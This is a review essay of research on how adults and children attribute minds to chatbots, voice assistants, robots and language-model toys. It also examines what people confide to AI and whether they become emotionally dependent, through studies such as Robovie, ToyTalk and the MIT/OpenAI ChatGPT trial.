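There are two reasons to be cautious about voice's apparent advantage. First, the researchers had checked that the voices differed by asking 216 people to rate them between "artificial" and "lifelike", which is also one of the pairs on the humanlike scale. To some extent, then, the experiment shows that people describe a more lifelike voice as more lifelike. Second, the humanoid robot, Epi, never moved, which may well have lowered its score on a scale that includes elegant movement. Haresamudram and colleagues suggest that an expectation gap also counted against it. They also cite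 a 2023 study by Luo and colleagues in which people found talking robots more humanlike than voice-only assistants.

Haresamudram (2025), in *Mind and Body*, had people rate 12 characters on the 18 mental capacities from the 2007 survey. Three characters were a human adult, a human infant and a dog. The rest were chatbots, speakers and robots, some of which participants watched on video and others they only imagined. Participants attributed broadly the same mental capacities to all the machines, whatever their form. They rated the machines about as high as a human adult on planning, communication and memory, but much lower on emotion, morality and other capacities involving feeling and reflection.

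The smart speaker was an exception, because people rated it lower when they imagined it than when they had watched one at work. The original division into agency and experience also did not reappear. Self-control and thought, for example, were now grouped with emotion rather than with planning. Nine of the 12 characters were machines, compared with only one in 2007, and changing the characters can change which capacities are grouped together. None of the machines was designed to express emotion, so the study does not show whether a robot that expresses emotion would seem to have more of a mind than a chatbot that does.

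Participants in Haresamudram's comparisons of speakers and robots saw all the machines on video. If Li's survey is right that physical presence matters more than having a body, a filmed robot shouldn't have much advantage over a filmed loudspeaker. But the advantages Li found were in persuasion and general impressions, not attributed mind, and a person may do what a robot asks without thinking it feels anything.

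Two studies from 2025 put language models into physically present robots. In *Exploring the Effect of Robotic Embodiment and Empathetic Tone of LLMs*, Darwesh, Singh and colleagues (2025) had 60 people talk about a fictional young woman in financial trouble with either a Pepper robot or a voice chatbot on a laptop. Both ran on GPT-4o, which the researchers had instructed to sound either empathetic or neutral. The robot's average score for perceived empathy was 25.3 with the empathetic tone and 25.7 with the neutral one, and the chatbot's scores were 24.1 and 24.8. There were no statistically significant differences in perceived empathy, trust, the sense of being with a social partner, or how many hours people offered to volunteer for the woman.

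With 30 people for each body, the study had a good chance of detecting only a fairly large effect of the body, about three-quarters of a standard deviation, and could easily have missed a modest one. The chatbot was also a strong comparison because it spoke aloud and showed its words on the screen. Kim and colleagues similarly found no clear difference in how humanlike the AI seemed as text, voice or the robot Pepper.

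In *AI or Human?*, Hriscu, Sanfeliu and Garrell (2025) asked 34 people to guess whether an AI or a human was operating a two-armed robot called IVO. GPT-4o-mini wrote the robot's replies for half of the participants, and a person typed them remotely for the other half. The robot spoke in the same synthetic voice for both groups. Each participant had four encounters with the robot, asking for information about a university building or handing over a parcel, and made a guess after each one.

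They were right 71 times out of 136, or 52%, which is no better than chance. They took the human for an AI 50 times but the AI for a human only 15 times. They answered "AI" about three-quarters of the time, whoever was in control. It made no difference whether the robot stood still or approached them and followed their head movements. The effective sample is smaller than 136, because each person met the same operator four times. The researchers also instructed the model to imitate the human operators and hide that it was an AI, and they delayed its replies to match human typing.

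### Intonation, presence or conversation

Intonation best explains why, in Schroeder and Epley's results, speech helped, a silent human on video did not, and flat speech lost its advantage. It also fits the large effect of voice on ratings of Otto. A lack of human intonation may also be why most listeners took the words of IVO's human operators for a machine's, since they heard them in a synthetic voice. That evidence is weaker, because people expect a robot to run on software however it sounds.

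Several findings count against intonation as the main explanation for attributed mind in general. Many people think there is some chance that a text chatbot is conscious, though it has no intonation. Adding a voice to Haresamudram's chatbot made no difference, and better voices did not make Otto seem more intelligent. Intonation may do more to persuade people that a human is present than that a known machine can think or feel. Synthetic voices now have much of the natural variation that Schroeder and Epley removed, so the flat voice in their fourth experiment is closer to an old voice assistant than to a current one.

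The evidence that a robot's physical presence matters comes mainly from Li's survey. Presence could also explain why Epi's body had so little effect on video. Yet Pepper had no clear advantage over a laptop in Darwesh and colleagues' study, even though it was in the room, and IVO seemed no more human when it approached people. Both studies were small, so they can't rule out an effect of presence. Presence may also change how people behave towards a robot without changing their beliefs about its mind, in which case Li's survey and the null results would both be right.

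The remaining explanation is that a machine seems to have a mind because it answers sensibly. This would account for the surveys of ChatGPT, the higher ratings after people saw a few of its replies, and Cicero's lead in agency. It might also explain why the 2025 comparison found so little difference between a robot and a laptop. When the same capable model supplies the words for both, the body may add little. On this view, voices and bodies had a larger effect on older machines because those machines talked badly. Comparing a study from 2016 with one from 2025 can't test this, since the questions and participants changed along with the machines.

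Conversational ability can't fully explain how much mind adults attribute to an AI. Schroeder and Epley kept the words the same and still found an effect of voice, as did Haresamudram and colleagues with Otto. Conversational ability also explains attributions of agency much better than attributions of experience. People rated ChatGPT, which can discuss grief at length, about as capable of pain and pleasure as a rock. They attributed the most experience to a robot dog that can't hold a conversation, though its rating was still very low. Looking like an animal may suggest feeling in a way that fluent language does not. If so, adults would be most likely to attribute feelings to an AI that converses well and has an animal's body, a combination that none of these experiments tested.

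## What children believe about assistants, robots and talking toys

Adults' answers are a poor guide to what children believe about machines. Children are still working out which things are alive, and they spend much of their day treating objects as if they were alive. A five-year-old who tucks a bear into bed and tells it not to be scared may believe the bear is scared or may be pretending. The child says the same thing either way, so researchers can't tell which is true if they only record what children say to a toy.

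### Alive, not alive and in between

The psychologist Jean Piaget held that children readily see intention and awareness in things that respond to them and seem to act on their own. *Anthropomorphism in Children's Interactions with LLM Chatbots* (Jayathilake and Ma, 2026) uses three of his stages to sort research on children and chatbots. From about age 2 to 7, children think in symbols and see things mainly from their own point of view. From about 7 to 11, they reason logically about concrete things, and from about 12 they can also reason abstractly. On this account, a talking toy should seem most alive to the youngest children.

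In a 2007 study by Jipson and Gelman, described in *Robovie, You'll Have to Go into the Closet Now* (Kahn, Kanda and colleagues, 2012), four- and five-year-olds rarely attributed biological properties to a robot dog, but they did think it could perceive things and had psychological abilities. It seems that even at that age, a child can think something has a mind without thinking it is alive.

In a 1995 study by Scaife and van Duuren, five-year-olds believed that people had brains but that robots, computers and dolls did not. Seven- and eleven-year-olds believed that a robot had a brain, though not quite the same as a human one. The older children may only have meant that the robot contained a computer, but they seemed to credit it with more than the younger children did. Researchers can therefore learn little about whether a child thinks a toy has thoughts or feelings from whether the child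 calls it alive, and they have to ask about each.

### Telling pretence from belief

People who treat a robot as a person may only be pretending, as Clark argued in a 2008 lecture that Kahn and colleagues discuss. Clark thought robots draw people into a pretence like that of a theatre audience, who get involved in the characters' lives without mistaking the actors for the people they portray.

Severson, one of Kahn's co-authors, tested the idea in a 2010 doctoral thesis with children aged 7 and 10 and a robot dinosaur called Pleo. If a child said that Pleo could feel a touch, Severson asked whether the child had to pretend that it could. Severson also asked about a dog, a stuffed dog, a tree and a computer. The answers showed that children were pretending when they attributed feelings to the stuffed dog, but not when they attributed social and moral qualities to Pleo.

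The comparison objects matter as much as the question. A child who denies pretending about everything, including a stuffed dog, may not have understood the question or may think that "pretending" means being silly. If the same child admits to pretending about the stuffed dog but not about the robot, the answer about the robot is some evidence of what the child believes. A living dog provides a check in the other direction, since nobody should have to pretend that it can feel. For a talking bear, a natural comparison is the same bear with its speaker switched off. Researchers should ideally ask after the game is over and the bear is out of earshot, because a child may not want to spoil the game or hurt the bear's feelings.

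Kahn and colleagues give two other reasons to think the children in their own experiment weren't pretending. The children mostly stuck to their views through an hour-long session, even when an interviewer pressed them to explain, and their behavior matched what they said. These reasons are weaker than Severson's result, because children can keep up a game for an hour, and children who are pretending that a toy is alive also behave as though it were.

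People can also pretend in a way that a single interview would not reveal. Kahn and colleagues compare this to a minister who preaches about God for years while privately doubting that God exists. Someone might likewise talk to a robot as a friend for years without quite believing that it is one.

### The robot in the closet

Kahn and colleagues' experiment involved 90 children, 30 each at ages 9, 12 and 15. Each child spent about 15 minutes with Robovie, a humanoid robot on wheels, which shook hands, showed the child coral and played a guessing game. It also asked for a hug, and 94% of the children gave it one. Then an experimenter interrupted the game during Robovie's turn and told the robot it had to go into the closet. Robovie objected that this was unfair, that it hurt its feelings and that it was scared of being in there alone. The experimenter put it in the closet anyway, and another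 researcher interviewed the child for 50 minutes.

| Percentage of children who said that... | Age 9 | Age 12 | Age 15 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robovie was intelligent | 93 | 73 | 70 | 79 |
| Robovie had feelings | 67 | 70 | 43 | 60 |
| Robovie could be their friend | 83 | 87 | 60 | 77 |
| Putting Robovie in the closet was not all right | 57 | 70 | 37 | 54 |
| Robovie should be paid for teaching all day | 50 | 50 | 24 | 42 |
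| Robovie should be allowed to vote | 53 | 27 | 20 | 33 |

For comparison, 98% of the children said that it would be wrong to put a person in the closet, and none objected to putting a broom there. The researchers also applied a stricter test of moral reasoning, in which a child had to say that the act was wrong, that it would still be wrong in a country where everybody did it, and that the reason was fairness or harm. By this test, 31% thought it was morally wrong to shut the robot away, compared with 74% for a person. Most children also thought it was fine for someone to own Robovie (14% objected) or to sell it.

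When the interviewer asked whether the robot Robovie was a living being, 14% of the children said yes and 48% said no. The other 38% wouldn't choose, and one of them called it "half living, half not". Kahn and colleagues speculate that such robots may come to form a category of their own, just as orange is neither red nor yellow.

The 15-year-olds were more sceptical than the younger children, and fewer than half of them thought the robot had feelings. The 9- and 12-year-olds differed little overall. The study had no adult group, so it can't show whether scepticism keeps growing or peaks in adolescence.

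Eight of the 90 children wanted to protect Robovie but mostly doubted that it had much of a mind. Children can object to harming a machine for other reasons, such as its price. Kahn and colleagues raise this problem about earlier research on the robot dog AIBO, which counted "not OK to throw it in the garbage" as moral concern. Comparing Robovie with a broom doesn't rule out this explanation, because a broom is cheap as well as mindless.

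Two features of the design probably raised the percentages. Robovie had told the children that it had feelings only minutes before the interviewer questioned them, and there was no comparison group whose robot went without protesting. A hidden operator controlled the robot because it couldn't have managed the conversation by itself, but when the interviewer said that another child thought a person at a computer was in control, 81% of the children disagreed.

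In 2012, these results were hard to apply to any robot on sale because the experiment relied on a hidden operator. A language model can now hold that kind of conversation, so the results may apply better to today's machines. But today's children have grown up with talking devices and might answer differently.

### What children do with toys that talk

Two studies from 2026 observed children with toys that ran on language models. In *Toys that listen, talk, and play*, Dangol, Wolfe and colleagues (2026) gave eight children aged 6 to 11 three toys from the company Curio that share the same conversational AI: Grok, a rocket; Gabbo, a robot; and Grem, which Curio presents as a wise storyteller. The children played with the toys in small groups over two sessions and finished comic strips about what might go wrong with such a toy.

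In *If My Toy Could Talk*, Xiao, Rajapaksha and colleagues (2026) worked with 76 children aged 7 to 9 at five American elementary schools. Each child brought in a toy, photographed it and used a website called ToyTalk to give it a job, a personality, rules and a voice. The children could then talk or type to the character while the toy's photograph stayed on the screen. The character ran on a small version of Meta's Llama model.

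The children with the Curio toys began much as they would with a new classmate, asking for the toy's name, birthday and favorite number and discussing whether it was a boy or a girl. One girl, whom the researchers call Ivy, was disappointed that it had no phone number, because she wanted it to be able to call them.

In ToyTalk, about three-fifths of the children's messages were probes, defined as messages that drew out or tested something about the toy. A third of the probes were about the toy's identity and nearly another third about what it knew. Only 4% were about its feelings towards the child or their relationship, such as "Do you like me?", and these came from 24 of the 68 children whose conversations the researchers analysed.

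The children's questions don't necessarily show that they saw the toy as a person. Asking a bear its favorite food is also an ordinary thing to do in a game, and a quick way to find out what a new gadget can do. The ToyTalk children had spent a week filling in worksheets about their toy's job and personality, so it isn't surprising that they then asked the toy about both.

Children tested the Curio toys with harder and harder sums, and one boy cheered when he found a question the toy couldn't understand. They also teased the toys. When one boy said he was smarter than the toy, it cheerfully agreed, and he called it "fake". Another decided that his toy was evil and asked, "Is that what an evil person would say?" when it denied this.

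The toys never responded as if offended, and the children's insults grew worse. Dangol and colleagues think the children learned that being unkind had no consequences. The children might also have stopped thinking of the toy as something they could hurt. These explanations suggest different things about whether the children thought the toy had a mind, and the study can't distinguish between them.

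At least 19 of the ToyTalk children told their toy something false to see whether it would agree. Others told the toy something about itself and later checked whether it remembered. One girl named her toy Mia and asked its name the next day. When a toy contradicted an established name or other detail, children corrected it in 34 of 36 episodes, for example by saying "Your name is Will."

Xiao and colleagues interpret this as a sign that children expect a character to stay the same once they have designed it. That expectation is at least as consistent with pretending the character is real as with believing it. A child pretending that the sofa is a ship will also correct anyone who treats it as a sofa, without believing it is a ship.

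One boy tickled a Curio toy's toes and was sorry that it didn't laugh. Another said, "it's weird when a stuffie knows 12 times 12." Both had an expectation gap because of the toy's soft body. The first boy expected it to react to touch, which it didn't, and the second expected less arithmetic than it could do.

Children also said that Alexa answered faster and interrupted less than the toy. A researcher asked two boys what they would think of Alexa if it had a stuffed toy attached, and one said that would be fine. Dangol and colleagues take this to mean that the toy's body wasn't the problem, though this is only one child's remark.

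ToyTalk offers a slightly better comparison, because the same model spoke for very different objects. Of the 71 toys the researchers could identify, 33 were stuffed animals, 11 were vehicles and 8 were dolls or other humanlike toys. The rest were characters from films and television or things such as a guitar and a tennis ball. Children imagined their toys doing considerably different things depending on the kind of toy. For example, a guitar would play music for sad people, and a tennis ball would fly.

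The rules about how the toy should treat people hardly varied. Most children wanted their toy to be kind and forbade it to be rude, whether it was a bear or a truck. Shape may therefore affect what children expect a toy to do more than how they expect it to treat them. The evidence is indirect, since the children chose their own toys and set most of these rules before any conversation. They then talked to a photograph on a website, so the study can't show what it is like for a child to hold a toy that answers back.

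Both studies are much better evidence of how children play with talking toys than of what they believe about them. Neither asked children whether they were pretending. Dangol and colleagues observed a handful of children who were used to designing technology with adults, and those adults were in the room. Xiao and colleagues had written records of thousands of messages but didn't interview the children about them.

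### Children under six

Researchers know least about the youngest children. Jayathilake and Ma reviewed 35 studies of children and chatbots published between 2022 and August 2025, and only about a fifth included children at Piaget's earlier stage.

*AI in the Early Years*, a 2026 University of Cambridge report by Goodacre and Gibson, is about generative AI toys for young children. Citing that report, Xiao and colleagues say that work with younger children shows problems with taking turns in conversation, with emotional responsiveness and with fitting the toys into pretend play. The problems with pretend play may affect what children believe about the toy. If a child declares that the bear is a doctor and the bear replies with a fact about hospitals, the bear has failed to play along. This might interrupt the game often enough to remind the child that the toy is a machine, or it might teach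 the child that the toy has a will of its own.

In one of the reviewed studies, *Hello, Mr Tree* (2025), Australian researchers used Anthropic's Claude to voice a cartoon tree meant to get children aged 3 to 5 to notice nature. According to Jayathilake and Ma, children sometimes tested the tree's loyalty by checking whether it remembered things they had told it. In this study and another with older children, some explained a chatbot's silence by saying that it was hungry, tired, scared or dead. A three-year-old may mean this literally, or may have no other words for something that has stopped working.

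In *I Said Knight, Not Night!* (2024), Li, Thomas and colleagues had 71 children aged 4 to 8 make up stories with an AI and with a human. Misunderstandings were more common with the AI, but the children tried to clear them up more often with the human. Children who attributed more mind to non-human things in general also made more effort to clear up misunderstandings, so this behavior could be a useful check on what young children say they believe. The check is imperfect, because a child might also give up on the AI because trying to clear things up seldom works.

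Jayathilake and Ma worry that the youngest children lack what they call dual consciousness, knowing that a chatbot is a program while treating it as a social being. In the studies they reviewed, a child might say that people had programmed the chatbot and then ask whether it was happy. They think dual consciousness protects children, and say that it is largely absent before about age seven.

The review's evidence for that absence is thin, and the absence may reflect a lack of research on younger children rather than a real difference in what they believe. One part of dual consciousness is recognising a chatbot's disclaimers, such as "As an AI language model". The only two studies that reported this had no participants under seven, so they could hardly have found it in younger children. For another part, seeing the chatbot as made by people but able to think for itself, the review cites a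 study of children aged 4 to 7.

The two halves of dual consciousness also may not conflict, although Jayathilake and Ma call them contradictory and describe the result as a suspension of disbelief, much as Clark did. Knowing that a toy is a program rules out feelings only for someone who already thinks programs can't have them. A child can believe both that people made a robot and that it has feelings, as many of the children who met Robovie may have done.

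### Is conversation enough?

Jayathilake and Ma also challenge the idea of comparing forms. They argue that responsive, coherent conversation may be enough to make children see a machine as something like a person, whatever it looks or sounds like. If they are right, a toymaker who wants to change how children see a talking bear would have to change what it says, because giving it a metal casing or a robot's face would do little.

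They base this on ten studies in which, they say, children strongly anthropomorphized things that looked nothing like a person, including a tree, an emu, a lagoon and cartoon animals. But their own breakdown lists only seven of the ten as having a non-human character. It includes the other three because they coordinated speech with text on a screen or connected the chatbot to physical objects and cameras.

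The non-human characters also had human cues. The tree had a cartoon face, and the review lists the voice as a humanlike feature in at least four of the seven studies. Lombard and Xu would count a face or a humanlike voice as enough to trigger a social response, regardless of the conversation. An emu that talks and has a face shows that children don't need a human body to see a character as a person, but it doesn't show that words alone are enough.

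The review also doesn't describe any of its 35 studies as varying the chatbot's shape while keeping the conversation the same. One study made a comparison among 36 children at a museum's mineral exhibits, but the review doesn't specify what was compared. Others compared an AI with a human partner. The review based its list of causes on what researchers reported had encouraged anthropomorphism, and most of the studies were small or exploratory, with a single session or a few short ones. The claim is therefore a reasonable hypothesis, but none of the reviewed studies tested it.

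In *What makes children perceive or not perceive minds in generative AI?* (2025), by Xu, Thomas and colleagues, 119 children aged 4 to 8 made up stories with one of three partners: an AI speaking through a loudspeaker, a person in the room, or a hidden person heard only through a loudspeaker. The children clearly distinguished the AI from the person they could see, but distinguished it less clearly from the hidden person. Children who couldn't see their partner judged by what the partner said and how they said it, while appearance mattered more to those who could.

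Conversation may therefore be enough mainly when children have no other evidence, as with a smart speaker. But Xu and colleagues changed whether children could see the human, not what the AI looked like. Seeing a person is overwhelming evidence that one is present, whereas the effect of seeing a plush rocket is less clear. It might make the AI seem less like a person than a voice alone does, or more like a creature with feelings. Flanagan and colleagues' comparison of children's beliefs about a voice assistant and a robot vacuum cleaner can't isolate the effect of appearance either, because the two products also differ in speech, movement and purpose.

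Children don't seem to need conversation to attribute social and moral qualities to a machine. The children in Severson's study attributed both to Pleo, a toy dinosaur that couldn't hold a conversation, and said they weren't pretending. AIBO, a robot dog, couldn't converse either, but in a 2009 study by Melson and colleagues that Kahn and colleagues describe, 76% of children gave it some moral standing, compared with 86% for a living dog. Some of them may only have thought it wasteful to destroy an expensive robot. None of these studies compared a talking plush animal with the same animal kept silent, or with the same voice coming from a plain speaker.

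## What people confide and how attached they become

Self-disclosure, or telling an AI personal things, varies in amount, intimacy and sensitivity. Amount is how much a person says, in words or minutes. Intimacy is how close the content comes to feelings and private experience. Sensitivity is how much harm or embarrassment it could cause if the wrong person heard it. Someone who tells a smart speaker about dinner plans for ten minutes discloses a fair amount, but nothing intimate or sensitive. A bank password is sensitive but not intimate. The message "I've started drinking again", typed to a chatbot, is only four words long but is both intimate and sensitive.

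Emotional dependence means needing the AI for comfort and being distressed at separation from it. Enjoying the conversations or having them every day isn't enough to count as dependence.

Confiding can lead to dependence. Cox (2025), in *Theory of Mind and Self-Disclosure to CUIs* (conversational user interfaces, such as chatbots and voice assistants), notes that disclosing can reduce stress. Someone who feels better after telling a chatbot about a bad day therefore has a reason to do so again. If the chatbot remembers what the person has said, starting again with anyone else takes more effort as that history grows. The person may also feel less need to tell a friend. Altman and Taylor's social penetration theory (1973) describes people growing close in a similar way, as each discloses more topics and more intimate details in response to the other. Studies that Cox cites found that people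 also disclose more to a chatbot that discloses something to them, even though the chatbot risks nothing by doing so.

Someone who is already attached to a chatbot will probably confide in it more, so a correlation between confiding and dependence is weak evidence that confiding causes dependence.

### Less judgement or more invitation

People may find it easier to admit something shameful to an AI whose form makes it seem less human, because it may seem less likely to judge them. But a more humanlike form may also encourage people to talk, because the AI may seem more interested in them.

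*It's Only a Computer* (Lucas, Gratch and colleagues, 2014) tested the effect of judgement without changing the interviewer's form. Participants had a health-screening interview with a virtual human, an animated interviewer on a screen. The researchers told some participants that the interviewer was automated and others that a person was controlling it. Those who believed it was automated said they were less afraid of disclosing and tried less hard to make a good impression. They also showed sadness more intensely, and observers rated them as more willing to disclose.

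Everyone saw the same kind of animated face, so the thought of a human behind it was apparently what held people back. These results cover how willing and open people were, not how many secrets they told. Being told that a computer was in charge may also have been more reassuring in 2014, when fewer people had reason to think a company would store and use the conversation.

Other work suggests that a body or face can inhibit people even when they know they are dealing with a machine. In *Anthropomorphic Interactions with a Robot and Robot-like Agent* (Kiesler, Powers and colleagues, 2008), either a humanoid robot or a similar-looking on-screen character interviewed people about their health. The robot was in the room for some participants and projected life-size on a screen for others. People were more engaged with the robot than with the on-screen character, but they admitted less of their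 undesirable behavior to it. They also ate less of the food on offer when the robot was in the room, as people tend to do in front of someone they want to impress.

Similarly, in a 2020 study by Pickard and Roster that Cox describes, people were more likely to disclose shame to a bodiless voice than to an agent with a body or a human interviewer. In another study that Cox cites, people were more willing to disclose to an "algorithm" than to a person or an "AI assistant", so even what a system is called can affect people's willingness to confide in it.

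The best evidence for the opposite effect comes from *Tell Me More!* (Laban, George and colleagues, 2021). In three experiments, each participant talked to a person, a humanoid robot and a voice assistant with no humanlike body. The researchers measured what people said and how their voices sounded, and asked how much they felt they had disclosed. Overall, people disclosed more to the human than to either machine, and whether the machine had a humanlike body affected the quantity and quality of their disclosures.

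On the whole, people's sense of how much they had disclosed matched the differences in what they said. But in an early report on the same project, *Let's Talk About It!* (2020), participants felt that they had disclosed more to the human, even though the content of what they said didn't differ between the three partners. The later paper has more evidence, but the earlier mismatch is still a good reason not to rely on questionnaires alone, because people may assume that they open up more to a human and answer accordingly.

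PsyPost reports a study in which people disclosed more to a chatbot that the researchers had introduced as human, even when they knew it wasn't. This seems to contradict Lucas and colleagues, but 22 participants and short conversations are far too little evidence to overturn the earlier result. Some participants may also have been trying to do what they thought the researchers expected.

Much of the conflict may come from the studies measuring different things. Kiesler and colleagues, and Pickard and Roster, looked at things people would rather hide, such as bad habits and shame, and found that people held back more when the AI had a body. Laban and colleagues mostly looked at how people talked about their lives in general, where there is less to hide and an attentive listener helps. A robot could therefore get someone to talk more than a text chat does but confess less. Word counts can also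 mislead. In Kim and colleagues' study, Pepper's gaze led one person to make random remarks, which add words without necessarily revealing anything private.

This explanation fits the studies, but none of them tested it by measuring the amount, intimacy and sensitivity of what people disclose together across all four forms. People also differ in how willing they are to disclose. Sundar and Kim found in 2019 that those who believed more strongly that machines are secure and trustworthy were more likely to give personal information to a conversational system. Cox concludes that findings on social presence, the sense of being with someone, still conflict.

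An AI's memory may affect what people confide as much as its face does. In another study by Cox and colleagues, people talked to a chatbot that remembered nothing between sessions. One participant didn't feel judged and compared it to "journaling with helpful prompts". An earlier study by Cox found that precise recall of what users had said before raised privacy concerns. *Not Forgotten* argues that people expect a humanoid robot to remember them. If so, the memory that makes it a better companion could also make them more careful about what they tell it.

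### Four weeks of ChatGPT in text and voice

These experiments mostly lasted a single session, which is too short for anyone to become dependent. Fang, Liu and colleagues from MIT and OpenAI ran the largest randomised trial to compare text with voice over a longer period, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025). They asked 981 adults, with an average age of about 40, to use ChatGPT (GPT-4o) for at least five minutes a day for 28 days.

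The researchers assigned each participant at random to one of three modalities:

- **Text:** ChatGPT with its default behavior.
- **Neutral voice:** a voice mode with instructions to be more professional.
- **Engaging voice:** a voice mode with instructions to be more responsive and expressive, in both its intonation and what it said.

They also assigned each person one of three kinds of conversation. Some people could talk about anything, some received a personal prompt each day, such as reflecting on what they were most grateful for, and some received an impersonal prompt each day, such as how historical events had shaped modern technology. Combined with the three modalities, this made nine groups.

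The team measured four outcomes: loneliness (on a scale of 1 to 4), socialising with real people (0 to 5), emotional dependence (1 to 5) and problematic use. Emotional dependence covered distress at separation from the chatbot and a sense of needing it. Problematic use meant excessive and compulsive use that harms the rest of a person's life.

In the first version of the paper, from March 2025, voice looked better than text on several outcomes after adjustment for how long people used the chatbot each day. The table gives daily minutes of use and the adjusted differences from text, where negative numbers are improvements.

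| Modality | Minutes a day | Loneliness | Emotional dependence | Problematic use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 4.35 | – | – | – |
| Neutral voice | 5.56 | −0.04 | −0.07 | −0.03 |
| Engaging voice | 6.16 | −0.03 | −0.11 | −0.04 |

These differences are statistically significant but small. Voice's advantage also shrank or disappeared among people who used the chatbot for longer. With heavy use, the neutral voice was associated with less socialising and more problematic use than text was.

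In this version, people given personal prompts ended up slightly lonelier than those who chose their own topics, but less dependent on the chatbot. Among heavy users, impersonal conversations were associated with greater dependence. This doesn't fit well with the idea that confiding leads to dependence. Perhaps people who work through a set question about gratitude treat it as an exercise, whereas someone who relies on ChatGPT for every small decision may come to need it without telling it anything intimate.

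In October 2025 the team released a revised version, retitled *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*. Its abstract reports no significant effects of the assigned conditions on any of the four outcomes, even though people and the chatbot behaved differently across conditions. It no longer reports that voice helps at low levels of use or that personal topics increase loneliness. As in the first version, people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, whichever condition they were in. The revision should replace the original claims about voice, which still appear in articles from spring 2025.

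### The trouble with adjusting for time

Random assignment makes groups alike at the start, apart from chance, so researchers can attribute later differences to what they assigned. They can still do this after adjusting for age or initial loneliness, because the assignment can't have changed either. Adjusting for time spent with the chatbot is a problem because the modality affected it. People assigned the engaging voice used the chatbot for about 40% longer each day than people assigned text.

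Suppose two people each spend six minutes a day with ChatGPT, one in the engaging-voice group and one in the text group. Six minutes is average for the voice group but well above average for the text group, so the text user may have been keener on the chatbot, or had a worse month, than most people in that group. An analysis that adjusts for time treats the two as comparable. If the text user ends up more dependent, the cause may be whatever made them a heavy user rather than typing. This bias would make voice look better than text, which is what the first version found.

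Adjusting for time can also hide a real effect, because if a voice makes people dependent by keeping them talking, the extra minutes are part of its effect. In the first version, more daily use went with higher dependence (coefficient 0.10). If that means 0.10 points per extra minute, the 1.8 extra minutes with the engaging voice would add about 0.18 points, more than cancelling its advantage of 0.11. This assumes that extra minutes cause dependence, which the trial can't establish, but it shows how voice could look better than text among people with equal use and still be no better overall.

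Comparing the groups as assigned, regardless of how much time people spent, avoids both problems, so the revised paper's finding of no significant effects is more informative about what happens when people are given a voice instead of text. It doesn't prove that modality has no effect. Average use was 5.3 minutes a day, barely above the required minimum, and the text group fell short of that minimum. The researchers also first measured dependence after a week of use, so the analysis could miss any attachment that formed in the first few days.

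The two voices in the trial also came with their own instructions, which changed what ChatGPT said as well as how it sounded. If the conditions had produced a clear difference, it would have been hard to tell whether intonation or wording caused it.

The link between heavy use and worse outcomes is also hard to interpret, because nobody was assigned to be a heavy user. The first version accounted for how lonely people were at the start, but that can't account for everything that happened during the month. A participant whose relationship ended in the second week might become lonelier and talk to ChatGPT more, even though the chatbot didn't cause the loneliness.

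*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being* (Phang and colleagues, 2025), a companion study of ordinary use, followed about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode over three months and surveyed more than 4,000 users. It also used automated classifiers to look for emotional cues in millions of conversations, without people reading them. A small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the most emotional conversations, and very heavy users showed more signs of dependence. A trial that reports averages can easily miss an effect confined to such a small group.

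### Is the chatbot making people lonely?

The trial by Fang and colleagues had no group that went without a chatbot. Loneliness and socialising both fell slightly across the groups over the four weeks, but the season or the holidays could explain both changes. Other trials included a group without a chatbot, but they tested only text.

The largest of these studies found harm. It followed 12,365 people for 28 days, half of whom had personal conversations with chatbots while the others carried on as normal (Fortune, 2026). Those who typed to the chatbots enjoyed the conversations but became lonelier and less satisfied with life than the control group. They also ate more meals alone and spent less time in person with friends and family. Because the researchers chose who talked to a chatbot, the study is much better evidence that the conversations caused these changes than a correlation with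 heavy use would be.

Smaller trials found that chatbots had little effect in either direction. In UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), 296 first-semester students spent two weeks texting a randomly chosen fellow student, chatting with a supportive AI or writing one sentence a day in a journal. Only those who texted a person became less lonely, and the chatbot did no better than the journal. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) followed 183 people for 21 days and found that a text companion had no overall effect on their social health. But those who saw the chatbot as more humanlike reported that it had affected their relationships more, which suggests that attributing a mind to a chatbot may matter.

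Another PsyPost article describes a more favorable study, in which 120 lonely students were less lonely after one, three and five months of using the companion chatbot Replika. People selected for being lonely often become less lonely anyway, so such a drop is convincing evidence that Replika helped only if it is larger than the drop among similar people who didn't use it.

Loneliness probably also leads people to use chatbots. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year. Increased social use of chatbots predicted increased loneliness when loneliness was measured by a single question about emotional isolation. On a broader and more stable measure of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but their chatbot use did not significantly predict how connected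 they felt later. Loneliness and chatbot use may therefore each increase the other.

On balance, this evidence suggests that typing to a chatbot doesn't cure loneliness. The largest trial suggests it may make loneliness worse, but that is less certain. None of these studies compared people given a robot or a speaker with people given a chat window, so they can't show whether a body would change the result.

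### Living with a robot, and losing one

For *Building Long-Term Human–Robot Relationships* (2023), Laban, Kappas and colleagues had 39 people talk to the robot Pepper ten times over five weeks. Participants spoke for longer as the weeks passed and came to see the robot as more social and competent. Their moods were better after the conversations, and they reported feeling less lonely over time.

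As social penetration theory would predict, disclosure grew over time, which counts against the idea that people talk to a robot only while it is new. But every participant talked to Pepper, so the improvements can't be separated from other changes in those weeks or from the effect of having a regular appointment to talk about oneself. The study shows that people can open up to a robot over time, but because Pepper appeared by video call, it doesn't show that the robot's presence in the room, or even its body, was the reason.

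Dependence on an AI is easiest to see when the AI stops working. Embodied, a California company, sold Moxie, a small robot with an animated face, for about $800. It was meant to help children aged roughly five to ten practise social and emotional skills. In December 2024 Embodied announced that it was closing after an investment fell through. Moxie's conversations depended on language models running on remote servers, so the robots would stop working once the company shut them down. Some parents posted videos of their children crying at the news, and the company provided a letter to help parents explain it. Embodied later released software that let technically skilled owners run a replacement server at home.

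The videos show that some children were badly upset, but not how many or for how long, since parents had little reason to film a child who wasn't upset. Crying doesn't by itself establish dependence, because children also cry over a lost teddy bear, and attachment to a teddy bear is ordinary and usually harmless. Someone would have had to ask about the weeks before and after to find out whether the children had come to need Moxie for comfort, for example whether they had gone to Moxie when they were upset and whom they went to afterwards.

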